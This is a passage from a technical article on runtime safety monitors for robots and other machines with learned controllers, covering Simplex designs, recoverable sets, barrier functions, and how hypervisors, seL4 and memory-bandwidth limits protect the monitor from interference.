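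The monitor has to check the next state as well as the present one. Suppose the robot scans ten times a second and is 2.2 metres from the wall at top speed. It can still stop with 10 centimetres to spare, so a monitor that checked only the present state would let it drive on. By the next scan it would be 1.9 metres away and unable to stop in time. A monitor that predicts this starts braking at 2.2 metres.

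Phan and colleagues list three ways to make this check. The simplest is to shrink the recoverable set by the maximum distance the machine can move in one period. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a common technique. On the robot, this adds 0.3 metres to the required gap, so the safe controller takes over whenever the gap at top speed is below 2.4 metres, even if the learned controller was about to brake. The monitor can also simulate one period with the proposed command, which avoids that unnecessary takeover but requires a good model. If the outcome is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the machine might reach and accept the command only if all of them are recoverable.

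Researchers have adapted Simplex to machines whose delay or physics can change. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes Net-Simplex, a version whose recoverable set accounts for a bounded network delay. Worn brakes need a different remedy because they change $f$ itself. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that the original design may stop working after such a physical failure, and use a safe controller that tolerates errors in the model.

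### Estimating the recoverable set with an ellipsoid

A simple formula gives the recoverable set for braking in a straight line, but most machines have no such formula. For an aircraft or a balancing robot, engineers often estimate the set with a Lyapunov function. The function's value is calculated from the machine's state and keeps falling while the safe controller is in charge, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging weight. If the value can only fall, a machine that starts in the region where the value is below a given threshold cannot leave that region.

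Take a cart on a rail with end stops one metre to either side of the middle. Its state is its position $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second. The safe controller pushes the cart back to the middle with an acceleration of $-p - v$. In matrix form, the state then changes according to

$$\dot{x} = Ax, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} p \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

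For a linear system like this one, the usual Lyapunov function is $V(x) = x^T P x$. To find the matrix $P$, the engineer chooses a matrix $Q$ that makes the decline certain and solves the equation

$$A^T P + P A = -Q$$

With $Q$ equal to twice the identity matrix, the solution is $V = 3p^2 + 2pv + 2v^2$. Under the safe controller, $V$ changes at the rate $-2p^2 - 2v^2$, which is negative unless the cart is at rest in the middle. The states with $V \le c$ form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The largest ellipse that fits between the end stops has $c = 2.5$. A cart that starts inside it will not hit an end stop while the safe controller is in charge, provided the motor can deliver the required acceleration of up to about 1.2 metres per second squared.

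The monitor needs only a few multiplications to check whether a predicted state is recoverable, because the harder computation is done in advance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains how an optimisation program can find the safe controller's settings and the matrix $P$ together, from a linear model of the machine and a list of safety limits. Engineers have used this method for the automated landing manoeuvres of an F-16 fighter jet.

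The ellipse leaves out many states from which the safe controller would succeed. In the middle of the rail, it includes speeds up to 1.12 metres per second, but the safe controller can stop the cart before it reaches the end stops from 1.83 metres per second. A monitor that uses the ellipse will therefore often take over when there is no danger.

An estimate of the recoverable region that is too small is much better than one that is too large, because wrongly excluding a state loses some performance, while wrongly including one may mean that the safe controller takes over when a collision is already unavoidable. Nesti and colleagues note that no formula gives the exact region for a nonlinear machine. They look for the largest-volume ellipsoid they can justify and treat every state outside it as unrecoverable.

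### Handing control back

In the original Simplex, a controller that had proposed a dangerous command stayed off until a person turned it back on. That makes sense for a faulty upgrade, but a neural network that misjudges one corner may drive well for the rest of the journey. Most designs for learned controllers therefore return control to the learned controller automatically.

If the monitor used the same boundary for both decisions, it would return control at the edge of the recoverable set. The learned controller would probably repeat its mistake, and the two controllers would alternate every few periods. To prevent this, designers let the learned controller resume only inside a smaller set. Nesti and colleagues did this in their pendulum experiment, with a threshold of 0.1 that they chose by trial. On the cart, a threshold at a tenth of the outer limit would be $V \le 0.25$. The learned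 controller could then resume only when the cart was within 32 centimetres of the middle and moving no faster than 39 centimetres per second.

A waiting time can serve the same purpose. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a path-following controller for a delivery robot that returns control only after a minimum time under the safe controller. They note that switching too quickly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each is stable by itself. This is consistent with Phan and colleagues' statement that the choice of handback rule does not affect safety, because the machine stays in the recoverable set as long as the monitor still checks every command, although it may shake or make no progress there.

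### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces a dangerous command entirely, whereas a control barrier function lets the monitor correct the command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Designs that make such corrections are called safety filters, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) places them in the same family as Simplex.

A barrier function $h(x)$ is positive for states inside the region the machine should stay in, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows $h$ to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

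$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. If the inequality holds at all times, $h$ can never fall faster than the curve $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. In each period, the filter looks for the command closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies the inequality:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u^L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

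If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

When a robot controlled by speed commands approaches a wall, $h$ can be the gap $g$ between them. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed $s$, so the inequality becomes $s \le \alpha g$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres from the wall and up to 2 when it is 2 metres away. If the learned controller commands 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 2 and leaves the turning rate unchanged. The filter intervenes earlier but more gently than the Simplex monitor, which, leaving delays aside, would allow full speed until 1.5 metres and then brake as hard as possible.

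The choice of $\alpha$ has to suit the brakes. A robot that follows the limit $s = \alpha g$ slows down at a rate of $\alpha s$. With $\alpha = 1$, this rate is at most 3 metres per second squared, which is the most the brakes can deliver. With $\alpha = 2$, the robot could keep its full speed until $g$ is 1.5 metres, but it would then have to brake at 6 metres per second squared, so no command the brakes can carry out would satisfy the inequality. A barrier that subtracts the braking distance, $h = g - s^2/2a$, avoids this problem because full braking always satisfies its inequality.

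Such a function is much harder to find for a complicated machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) call this an open problem for nonlinear machines with limited actuators in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They add that two safety limits can conflict, so that no command satisfies both, and that the guarantee is lost if the solver fails or finishes late. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes in the state can also switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

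*Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (Thomas, He and Sentis, 2018) combines several Lyapunov functions, each valid around a different resting position, into one barrier function. The resulting safe region is a union of overlapping ellipsoids, which can cover more of the recoverable states than a single ellipsoid. The safety controller respects the actuators' limits and overrides the original controller only when necessary.

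### Neural Simplex

A fallback or filter prevents harm from a bad command, but the learned controller may propose the same command again. Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to reduce this repetition by adding a program that retrains the neural network during operation.

The network is retrained while the safe controller is in charge. It keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. Instead, a simulator predicts the state each command would have produced in the next period. The retraining program gives the network a large penalty if that state would have been unrecoverable, while a safe command receives a score for performance. The monitor then returns control to the network either when a simulation shows that the retrained network would not trigger another takeover for a certain number of periods, or when the machine has moved far enough from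 the switching boundary.

The penalty matters to whether training succeeds. Phan and colleagues tried training a network on a simulated pendulum by showing it the safe controller's commands as corrections. The network kept proposing unrecoverable commands because it had never received a bad score for them, whereas a network that received penalties stopped proposing them.

Phan and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, which had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At top speed, the safe controller took over if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle was less than 41 centimetres. The network got control back at 81 centimetres. They started the rover from 10,000 random positions, and the safe controller took over in 456 of the runs. It was in control for 70,974 periods, and the network received one training update in each.

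They then compared the original and retrained networks on 1,000 other runs, without a safe controller. A run ended as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Extending the original training by three million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining focuses on the situations the machine encounters. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout training and testing, so the result shows improvement in a familiar environment. The eight remaining runs show that retraining does not replace the monitor. Retraining also does not protect against malware, because an intruder who controls the rich domain can ignore the retrained weights.

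### Black-Box Simplex

The designs above all require engineers to prove in advance that either a safe controller or a barrier function has certain properties. Such a proof can be very difficult to produce for a group of aircraft or robots that must avoid one another. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents a design that removes this requirement by checking a complete recovery plan while the machine operates. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) The design is known as Black-Box Simplex because its monitor needs no information about how either controller works.

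A recovery plan is a list of commands that brings the machine to a state where it can safely remain. For the braking robot with ten periods a second, the plan might be to brake fully for ten periods, since it takes one second to stop from 3 metres per second. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its plan might instead end on a course that leads away from all other aircraft.

The monitor always keeps one plan that it has already checked. In each period, the learned controller proposes its next command, and a backup planner proposes a recovery plan that would start right after that command. The monitor simulates the command followed by the whole plan. If the machine stays safe throughout and ends in a permanently safe state, the monitor passes on the command and stores the new plan. If not, it discards the command and the new plan, and carries out the next command of the old plan. The planner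 can propose another plan in the next period.

The safety proof resembles the one for ordinary Simplex. The machine starts with a checked backup plan. Each accepted command comes with a new checked plan, and if a command is rejected, the machine follows the rest of the old plan, which the monitor has already found safe. The backup planner can therefore be an unverified neural network or a complex, unverified optimisation program. If it produces nonsense or crashes, the machine follows the stored plan to its end. Engineers still have to trust the monitor, the model it uses for the simulation and the list of permanently safe states.

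In one experiment, neural networks steered simulated F-16s to avoid collisions but occasionally gave unsafe commands. The aircraft came within 175 feet of each other without Black-Box Simplex, but no closer than 1,602 feet with it. Checks in the study's tests took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, much less than the rover's period of 100 milliseconds. The monitor used the same kind of simulation as the experiment itself, so the results do not show how well the design works with an inaccurate model.

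### Knowledge, computing cost and interruptions

An ellipsoid requires a long calculation before the machine goes into service and almost none afterwards, while Black-Box Simplex requires less proof in advance but more computing in every period. The last column of the table is based on how the designs work rather than on a common test, because the published experiments use different machines and tasks.

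| Design | What engineers must know about the machine | Computing in each period | Effect on useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with an ellipsoid | A model of the machine under the safe controller, and proof that the controller succeeds inside the ellipsoid | A short prediction and a few multiplications | Full takeovers, often earlier than necessary |
| Control barrier function | How each command changes the state, and a barrier that respects the actuators' limits | A small optimisation problem, which can be hard for some machines | Frequent but small corrections near the edge |
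| Neural Simplex | The same as for Simplex, plus a simulator and access to the network's weights | The Simplex check, plus retraining while the safe controller is in charge | Full takeovers that become rarer in familiar situations |
| Black-Box Simplex | A model that stays accurate for the whole recovery plan, and a set of permanently safe states | A simulation of the whole plan | Few takeovers with a good planner, many with a poor one |

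An inaccurate model harms all of these designs. An ordinary Simplex monitor predicts only one period ahead, and the fallback keeps measuring the state, so it corrects its own small errors. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the error grows until the plan ends. Designers can allow for this by simulating a range of conditions, but the monitor will then reject more plans.

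The time a check takes affects safety as well as the price of the processor. If a check takes longer than one control period, the monitor has no result when the motors need a command. Black-Box Simplex can then continue with its stored plan, but designers using a barrier filter have to provide a separate fallback for when the solver does not finish in time.

For a small robot with a well-understood fallback, the ellipsoid is usually the best starting point because its check is easy to verify and always takes about the same time. Barrier functions suit machines on which a sudden takeover would be dangerous or a nuisance. Black-Box Simplex is most useful when nobody can write down a good fallback in advance.

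### Less cautious switching

A monitor that takes over too often defeats the purpose of using a learned controller, and operators may switch the monitor off. Much of the research since the first Simplex designs has therefore aimed to enlarge the region in which the learned controller may act while keeping the safety guarantee.

While the machine is running, a monitor can use its present state to compute a region that contains every state it could reach within a short time. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this method to self-driving vehicles, where the monitor switches to the safe controller if the region touches an obstacle or the region that another vehicle could reach. Because the calculation covers only the current situation, it can allow commands that a fixed ellipsoid would rule out. However, it takes a lot of computation, and the computed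 region is always somewhat larger than the true one. The excess grows with each step of the calculation and eventually causes unnecessary takeovers.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses the problem of limited processor time. It presents several safe controllers that run at different rates and a rule for switching between them based on the machine's state. A controller that runs less often leaves more computing time for other programs but reacts later, so the slower ones are suitable only when the machine is well within its safe limits.

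In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues do the slow calculation at the design stage and keep more of its detail. Their delivery robot has to stay within one metre of its path. Whether it can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a single recovery region valid for every bend has to be small. They instead calculated a separate region for each narrow range of bends, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each safe controller. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions for the bends just ahead. It can choose between two safe controllers, a slower one that can recover from more situations and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. The monitor accepts a command if either controller could recover from its result.

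In 1,000 simulated runs with a steering fault, this monitor let the robot drift an average of 44 centimetres from the path before taking over. With only one safe controller, it took over at an average of 39 or 41 centimetres, so the second controller brought a modest gain. The robot never went beyond the one-metre limit. On the real robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond period.

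The real robot behaved differently from the model, which left out wheel slip and motor response time. When the monitor predicted one period ahead, as the theory requires, the robot broke the limit with every combination of safe controllers, and the largest deviations ranged from 5 to 11 metres. Jäger and colleagues then extended the prediction to half a second, and each safe controller by itself kept the robot within one metre. Using both together, which gives the learned controller more freedom, still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. When the monitor predicted three quarters of a second ahead, no deviation exceeded 69 centimetres.

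Finally, they let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot through a city course, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. The monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 42 centimetres of the path. However, they made only three runs and found the prediction time by experiment. The proof applies to the model, but the real robot's safety depended on a margin that nobody has yet derived from its physics. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits in the calculation at the design stage, so that a proof can replace this tuning.

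## How is the safety logic protected when both run on one computer?

The Simplex argument assumes that nobody can alter the safety monitor and that it always finishes on time. Neither assumption holds if the monitor is an ordinary program on the same Linux system as the learned controller.

Linux normally keeps programs out of each other's memory. The processor runs the core of the operating system, the kernel, in a privileged mode, and the kernel maintains tables of the memory that each program may use. Malware that takes over the kernel can rewrite those tables. It could then change the monitor's stopping distance from 2.1 metres to zero, send its own commands to the motors, or never give the monitor any processor time. An accidental kernel crash also stops both programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year, based on a public list of vulnerabilities.

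The monitor therefore needs a boundary that still works after an attacker has taken over the rich domain's operating system.

### Five kinds of boundary

The table runs from the strongest physical separation to the weakest.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What the two sides still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate boards | Separate processors and memory | A data cable, usually the battery, sometimes sensors | Space, weight, power and a second computer to maintain |
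| Dedicated chip or FPGA | Its own small processor or its own circuits | The power supply, and on a combined chip often the main memory | Hardware design work, and room for only a simple fallback |
| Hypervisor or separation kernel | A privileged program and the processor's memory protection | Caches, main memory and internal connections | Some processor time, careful configuration, and trust in the hypervisor |
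| Secure mode of the processor | A hardware state that memory and devices check | Processor cores, caches and main memory | Specialised software, usually in a single secure compartment |
| Containers | The kernel of the host operating system | The kernel and all the hardware | Little computing time, but the whole kernel has to be trusted |

With separate boards, an intruder on one board can reach the other only by sending messages. Nesti and colleagues note that many earlier designs for neural networks used separate boards. They rejected this approach for their own design because duplicate hardware doesn't suit machines with tight limits on size, weight and power.

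An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. A check built from these circuits runs without an operating system and can take the same number of clock cycles every time. But if the rich domain can load a new configuration into the FPGA, malware in that domain can replace the check.

The rover uses a hypervisor called CLARE, which runs directly on the hardware and keeps both domains on one chip, a Zynq UltraScale+. A separation kernel does a similar job, and its compartments can hold single programs as well as whole operating systems. It uses as little code as possible, which makes it easier to audit. *TenonOS* (2025), which presents an operating system for embedded computers, reports that some hypervisors that run directly on the hardware have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to audit fully.

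The best-known secure mode is Arm's TrustZone, which phones use to protect encryption keys. The hardware marks some memory and devices as secure, and software in the normal mode cannot reach them. Since both modes use the same processor cores, a safety monitor in the secure mode also needs a timer that the normal operating system cannot switch off. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) sorted 180 published flaws in car-chip software by location. It found 86.6% of them in the kernel and 1.5% in the secure environment. Secure environments contain much less code, and fewer outsiders can examine it, so the difference doesn't measure how much safer each line is.

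Containers separate groups of programs that share one operating system kernel. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone whose advanced controller runs inside a container and whose safety controller runs outside it. With an otherwise idle container, the drone's four processor cores were free 95 to 99% of the time, about the same as without one. With a virtual machine, they were free only 77 to 86% of the time, but that virtual machine emulated a different processor in software, which is much slower than using a hypervisor on the real one.

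Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not escape the container. They used Linux because no verified operating system ran on the available autopilot hardware, and they recommend a verified one for real use. A container on ordinary Linux protects well against a program that uses too much memory or processor time, but poorly against an intruder with a kernel exploit.

### Memory, devices and motors

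Spatial isolation starts with memory. Under a hypervisor, every memory access from the rich domain goes through two tables. Linux fills in the first, which translates a program's address into what Linux uses as a physical address. The hypervisor fills in the second, which translates that address into a location in the memory chips. If the second table has no entry for the safe domain's memory, no instruction in the rich domain can read or change it, even if malware controls all of Linux.

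These tables apply only to the processor. Network cards, graphics processors and many other devices can read and write memory by themselves, through direct memory access (DMA). Without further protection, malware could make the rich domain's network card write the next packet over the monitor's program code.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by translating and checking the addresses that devices use. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, measured how much time this protection adds on a board from the same chip family as the rover's. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small store, which on this board had 64 entries for each group of devices. When several devices compete for those entries, the IOMMU has to look up translations in main memory again, which made small transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. Designers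 have to allow for that delay if the safe domain's lidar or motor connection uses DMA.

The safe domain also needs sole control of the actuators. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, describes an earlier design from the rover's research group in which only the safe domain can reach them. Both domains can use simple sensors. The rich domain gets the cameras, fast network connections and graphics processors, mostly because their drivers exist only for systems like Linux. On the rover, engineers fix the device assignments when they configure the hypervisor, which enforces them during operation.

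A hypervisor can thus enforce the no-bypass condition by leaving the rich domain no address through which it could command the motors. But the assignment must cover the whole path to the motors, because a cable shared with the rich domain's devices would allow forged commands, as on the car network described earlier.

The two domains still have to exchange data, and they can do this safely through two buffers in shared memory, one for each direction. The safe domain writes measurements into one buffer, which the rich domain can only read. The rich domain writes commands into the other, which the safe domain treats as untrusted input. Malware can write anything to the command buffer, but it cannot change a measurement that the safe domain will use later.

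### A command's path to the motors

Suppose the rover's domains exchange messages with a fixed layout. A measurement contains a sequence number and the three lidar distances, and a command contains a sequence number, a speed and a turning rate. One round then looks like this:

1. The safe domain writes measurement 4,217 into its outgoing buffer and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The neural network reads the distances and writes a command of 1.5 metres per second, with a slight left turn, into the other buffer. It adds the number 4,217 to show which measurement it used.
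3. The safe domain copies the command into its private memory. All further checks use this copy, because malware could otherwise change the speed after the check and before the motors receive it.
4. The format check confirms that the message has the right length and that both values are ordinary numbers. Computers have a special value for "not a number", and any comparison with it comes out false. A program that rejects speeds above 3 would therefore accept it.
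5. The range check confirms that the speed and turning rate are within the rover's physical limits.
6. The age check compares 4,217 with the latest measurement number and looks up when the safe domain sent that measurement. A time written by the rich domain would be useless here, since malware could write any time it wanted.
7. The safety monitor checks whether the command leads to a recoverable state. The safe domain then sends either this command or the safe controller's to the motors.

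The first checks protect the safe domain's software from malformed input, and only the last one considers the walls.

The system also needs a rule for missing commands. Biondi and colleagues use a watchdog, a timer that makes the safe domain switch to the safe controller when the learned controller's output is late. Chen and colleagues tested a similar rule on their drone. The safety side sent 52-byte messages with motion measurements into the container 250 times a second and received 29-byte motor commands 400 times a second. When they shut down the controller in the container during flight, the monitor detected that commands had stopped and switched to the safety controller.

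The drone's domains communicated through a network connection inside the computer. When a program in the container flooded this connection with packets, the drone began to fly in widening circles. It recovered after a separate check on its tilt and heading made the monitor stop reading messages from the container. A shared buffer with room for a single command would avoid a queue of messages, because each new message would overwrite the last. The safe domain would read the buffer once per period, no matter how often the rich domain wrote to it.

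### Reserving processor time, cache and memory bandwidth

Temporal isolation starts with the processor cores. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) describes static partitioning, in which engineers assign the hardware to virtual machines in advance. Each virtual processor usually gets its own physical core, as in the hypervisor Bao, so a busy neural network can't take processor time from the monitor. However, the cores still compete for shared caches and memory connections, according to the survey.

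A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Each core normally has a private cache, and all the cores share a larger one. If the rich domain fills the shared cache with camera images, it pushes out the monitor's data, and the monitor has to fetch it again from the much slower main memory. Cache partitioning prevents this by giving each domain its own part of the shared cache.

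The domains also compete for main memory, so designers limit how much data each core may transfer. MemGuard, an addition to Linux widely used in research, counts each core's memory accesses and pauses the core once it uses up its allowance for the current period, typically a millisecond. The rover's hypervisor offers both cache partitioning and reserved memory bandwidth.

### Slowing a neighbour through shared memory

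Experiments at the University of Kansas show that reserving a core for the safety logic is not enough, because programs on other cores can still slow it down. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) compares how long a test program took on one core of a small computer when it ran alone and when programs on the other three cores were writing to memory as fast as possible. The interfering programs had no special rights and could not reach the test program's memory, but on a Raspberry Pi 3 they made it take up to 346 times as long.

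Partitioning the shared cache left the test program about as slow as before, even though it kept the program's data in the cache and cut the share of requests that the cache could not serve from 20.25% to 0.32%. Bechtel and Yun traced the problem to a small buffer in which the cache holds data on its way out to main memory. Partitioning divides the cache's storage space but not this buffer, and when the buffer is full, the cache stops serving all cores, even when they request data it already holds.

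The 346-fold slowdown is an extreme case, because the test program did little except read from the shared cache. Image-processing programs on the same computer took up to 81 times as long. Small embedded programs, which mostly worked within their private caches, took up to 5.4 times as long. A monitor check that normally takes 2 milliseconds would take 11 milliseconds if slowed by a factor of 5.4, which is harmless on the rover, but 162 milliseconds if slowed by a factor of 81, well over the rover's 100-millisecond period.

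The slowdown also depended heavily on the hardware. The older Raspberry Pi 2 showed no significant slowdown, although its processor cores have a similarly simple design. Designers therefore have to measure the effect on their own board rather than infer it from another.

Limiting memory traffic did help. Bechtel and Yun extended MemGuard with separate limits for reading and writing, because writing caused most of the slowdown and ordinary programs depend more on reading. When each interfering core was limited to writing 50 megabytes per second, the slowdown fell from 345 times to 1.2 times. Most of the ordinary programs they tested ran at nearly full speed under such limits.

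Chen and colleagues flew a drone controlled by a Raspberry Pi 3, with one of the four cores reserved for the container. When a program in the container began to use memory heavily, the drone drifted and soon crashed. With MemGuard, it wobbled briefly and then held its position. The safety controller was intact in both flights, but the drone crashed without MemGuard because its control software could not run in time.

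Bechtel and Yun (2020), in *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, extended the attacks to two embedded computers with more complex processors. Later work from the same university found that a limit on total traffic can also miss the problem. Main memory consists of many banks that can work at the same time, but a single bank handles requests one after another. If every request goes to a different row of the same bank, the memory can deliver only

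$$B = \frac{64 \text{ bytes}}{t_{RC}}$$

where 64 bytes is the amount per request and $t_{RC}$ is the minimum time between opening two rows. On a Raspberry Pi 5, $t_{RC}$ is 60 nanoseconds, so $B$ is about 1.07 gigabytes per second, while the advertised peak is 17.1. Faster memory hardly improves $B$, because manufacturers have mainly added banks and sped up the connections, and $t_{RC}$ has stayed nearly the same for generations.

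Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, tested the effect on a Raspberry Pi 5. Three programs that wrote to a single memory bank slowed a neighbouring program by a factor of 88 while producing less than 440 megabytes of traffic per second. Programs that read from all the banks produced far more traffic but did less damage. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes a similar effect in shared caches, which also consist of banks. The affected program slowed by a factor of up to 10, even though it had its own core and its own part of the cache.

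A designer can still set the traffic limit low enough for the worst case. In a simulated computer, Sullivan and colleagues kept the slowdown to about 10% with a limit of 53 megabytes per second, which is very little for a domain that has to process camera images. They therefore designed a circuit that applies the limit to each bank separately. It protected the critical program about as well and let ordinary programs run 5.74 times as fast on average. The circuit would add less than half a percent to the chip's area, but the processors in today's robots don't have it.

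In November 2026, Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues reported in *SBA* that a program with no special rights could cause slowdowns of more than 1,000 times on Intel and AMD computers with less than 1 gigabyte per second of traffic. Intel's built-in bandwidth control did not stop the attack even at its strictest setting. AMD's can set a low enough limit, but also slows harmless programs on the same core. A software defence that watches for long queues in the memory system, instead of heavy traffic, reduced the slowdown of a language model to about 8%. These computers were servers and desktops, and the worst-affected programs used memory intensively, so a small monitor on a robot would probably slow down less.

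Engineers should therefore measure the safety monitor's longest running time while the rich domain deliberately overloads the memory. They can also make the monitor small enough to fit in a private cache, or run it on a processor with its own memory.

### Shared graphics processors

Neural networks often run on a graphics processor (GPU). A hypervisor can give each domain its own processor cores, but small computers usually have only one GPU. Many GPUs and similar accelerators cannot quickly interrupt a calculation, so the safe domain may have to wait while the rich domain runs a large network. Malware could submit long calculations on purpose to cause such delays.

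Biondi and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving the GPU to the rich domain alone. Within that domain, they propose software that schedules several neural networks so that their delays have known limits, which determine how long the watchdog waits. The safe domain's monitor and fallback therefore have to run on ordinary processor cores, which rules out most methods of recognising obstacles in camera images. This is one reason the rover's safe domain relies on three distances measured by lidar.

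Even then, the GPU affects the safe domain indirectly. On many small computers, it shares main memory with the processor cores and accesses it through DMA. The IOMMU has to restrict which addresses the GPU can reach, and the bandwidth limits have to cover the GPU's traffic. MemGuard would miss this traffic because it only counts accesses by processor cores. *TenonOS* notes more generally that many hypervisors were originally developed for servers with uniform hardware and have difficulty managing GPUs, FPGAs and AI chips.

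### What the seL4 proofs establish and assume

All of these arrangements depend on the software that enforces them. Of such software, seL4, the small operating system kernel introduced earlier, has the strongest evidence behind it. In seL4, a program needs a capability, a kind of key that programs cannot forge, to use a piece of memory, a device or a message channel. Engineers can run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and give Linux no capability for the motors.

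Its developers first proved functional correctness, which, as mentioned earlier, means that the kernel's C code meets its specification. This rules out crashes and many of the programming errors that attackers exploit. Further proofs build on this one and show that the specification can enforce integrity, confidentiality and availability, so a compartment cannot change or read another's data without permission, or use up the other's memory. On some processors, a separate tool also proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which completed the security proofs for the C code on those processors.

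According to Heiser, the original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so proving the same about Linux is unrealistic.

The proofs also rest on assumptions listed in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as described. About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, must be correct. Devices with DMA must be absent or behave properly, because the proof no longer applies if a device overwrites the kernel. Designers normally use an IOMMU to control such devices, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of seL4 accounts for it. A rover with an untrusted network card would therefore depend on the IOMMU, which the proofs don't cover.

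The verified versions also use only one processor core, whereas a typical robot design gives each domain its own core. Heiser says a multicore version is in development. He also says the proofs do not cover hardware that attackers can make misbehave, for example with Rowhammer.

The proofs cover what the kernel does but not how long the hardware takes, so they don't rule out leaks through timing differences or the slowdowns that Bechtel and Yun measured. A version of seL4 for real-time systems can limit a program to a fixed share of processor time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the real-time version has a proof of functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V processors, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress. Researchers have calculated the longest time that the kernel itself can take on some RISC-V processors.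 Neither the proof nor this calculation sets an upper bound on how much a neighbouring core or a GPU can slow the safety monitor's own code.

Such assumptions matter in practice. The same release, from July 2026, fixed a flaw that let a program with certain capabilities crash the kernel on older 32-bit Arm processors. Verified versions had the flaw too, because the proofs assume that cache-management operations work correctly. Another flaw let a virtual machine and its support software together run their own code with the kernel's full rights, but only in unverified versions for Intel and AMD processors. According to the release notes, some of the other bugs were found during work on the new proofs.

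This record supports the proofs more than it weakens them. The two serious flaws were in places the developers had already said were unproved, so engineers who use seL4 know where to focus their reviews and tests.

### Mixed-trust computing

A hypervisor normally gives the safe controller its own virtual machine and operating system. In 2019, Dionisio de Niz and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed mixed-trust computing, which puts a small safe controller inside the hypervisor instead. Linux and the untrusted controller run in a virtual machine above it. The hypervisor has to be small enough for its developers to verify its memory protection.

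Each control task then has an untrusted part under Linux and a trusted part in the hypervisor. The hypervisor starts a timer at the beginning of each period, and Linux cannot stop it. If the untrusted part has delivered a command before the timer runs out, the trusted code checks it and passes it on if it is safe. Otherwise the hypervisor interrupts Linux and computes a safe command. The latest moment for this is

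$$t_{\text{switch}} = D - C - W$$

where $D$ is the deadline, $C$ the longest time the trusted part can take, and $W$ the longest time it may have to wait for other work in the hypervisor. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, 4 milliseconds of computing and 1 of waiting, the hypervisor has to step in after 95 milliseconds.

The design needs no second operating system, and it works even on a single core because the hypervisor can always interrupt Linux. However, the safe controller's code runs with the machine's highest privileges, so an error in it could damage the hypervisor's memory protection. Developers therefore have to verify this code as strictly as they verify the hypervisor, which limits the fallback to something simple, such as braking.

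Programs on other cores can still slow the trusted part through shared memory. If they increase its running time from 4 milliseconds to 40, a switch after 95 milliseconds produces a command at 136 milliseconds, which misses the deadline. To allow for this slowdown, the hypervisor would have to step in after 59 milliseconds, and the learned controller would lose more than a third of its computing time in every period.

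### Flaws in hypervisors

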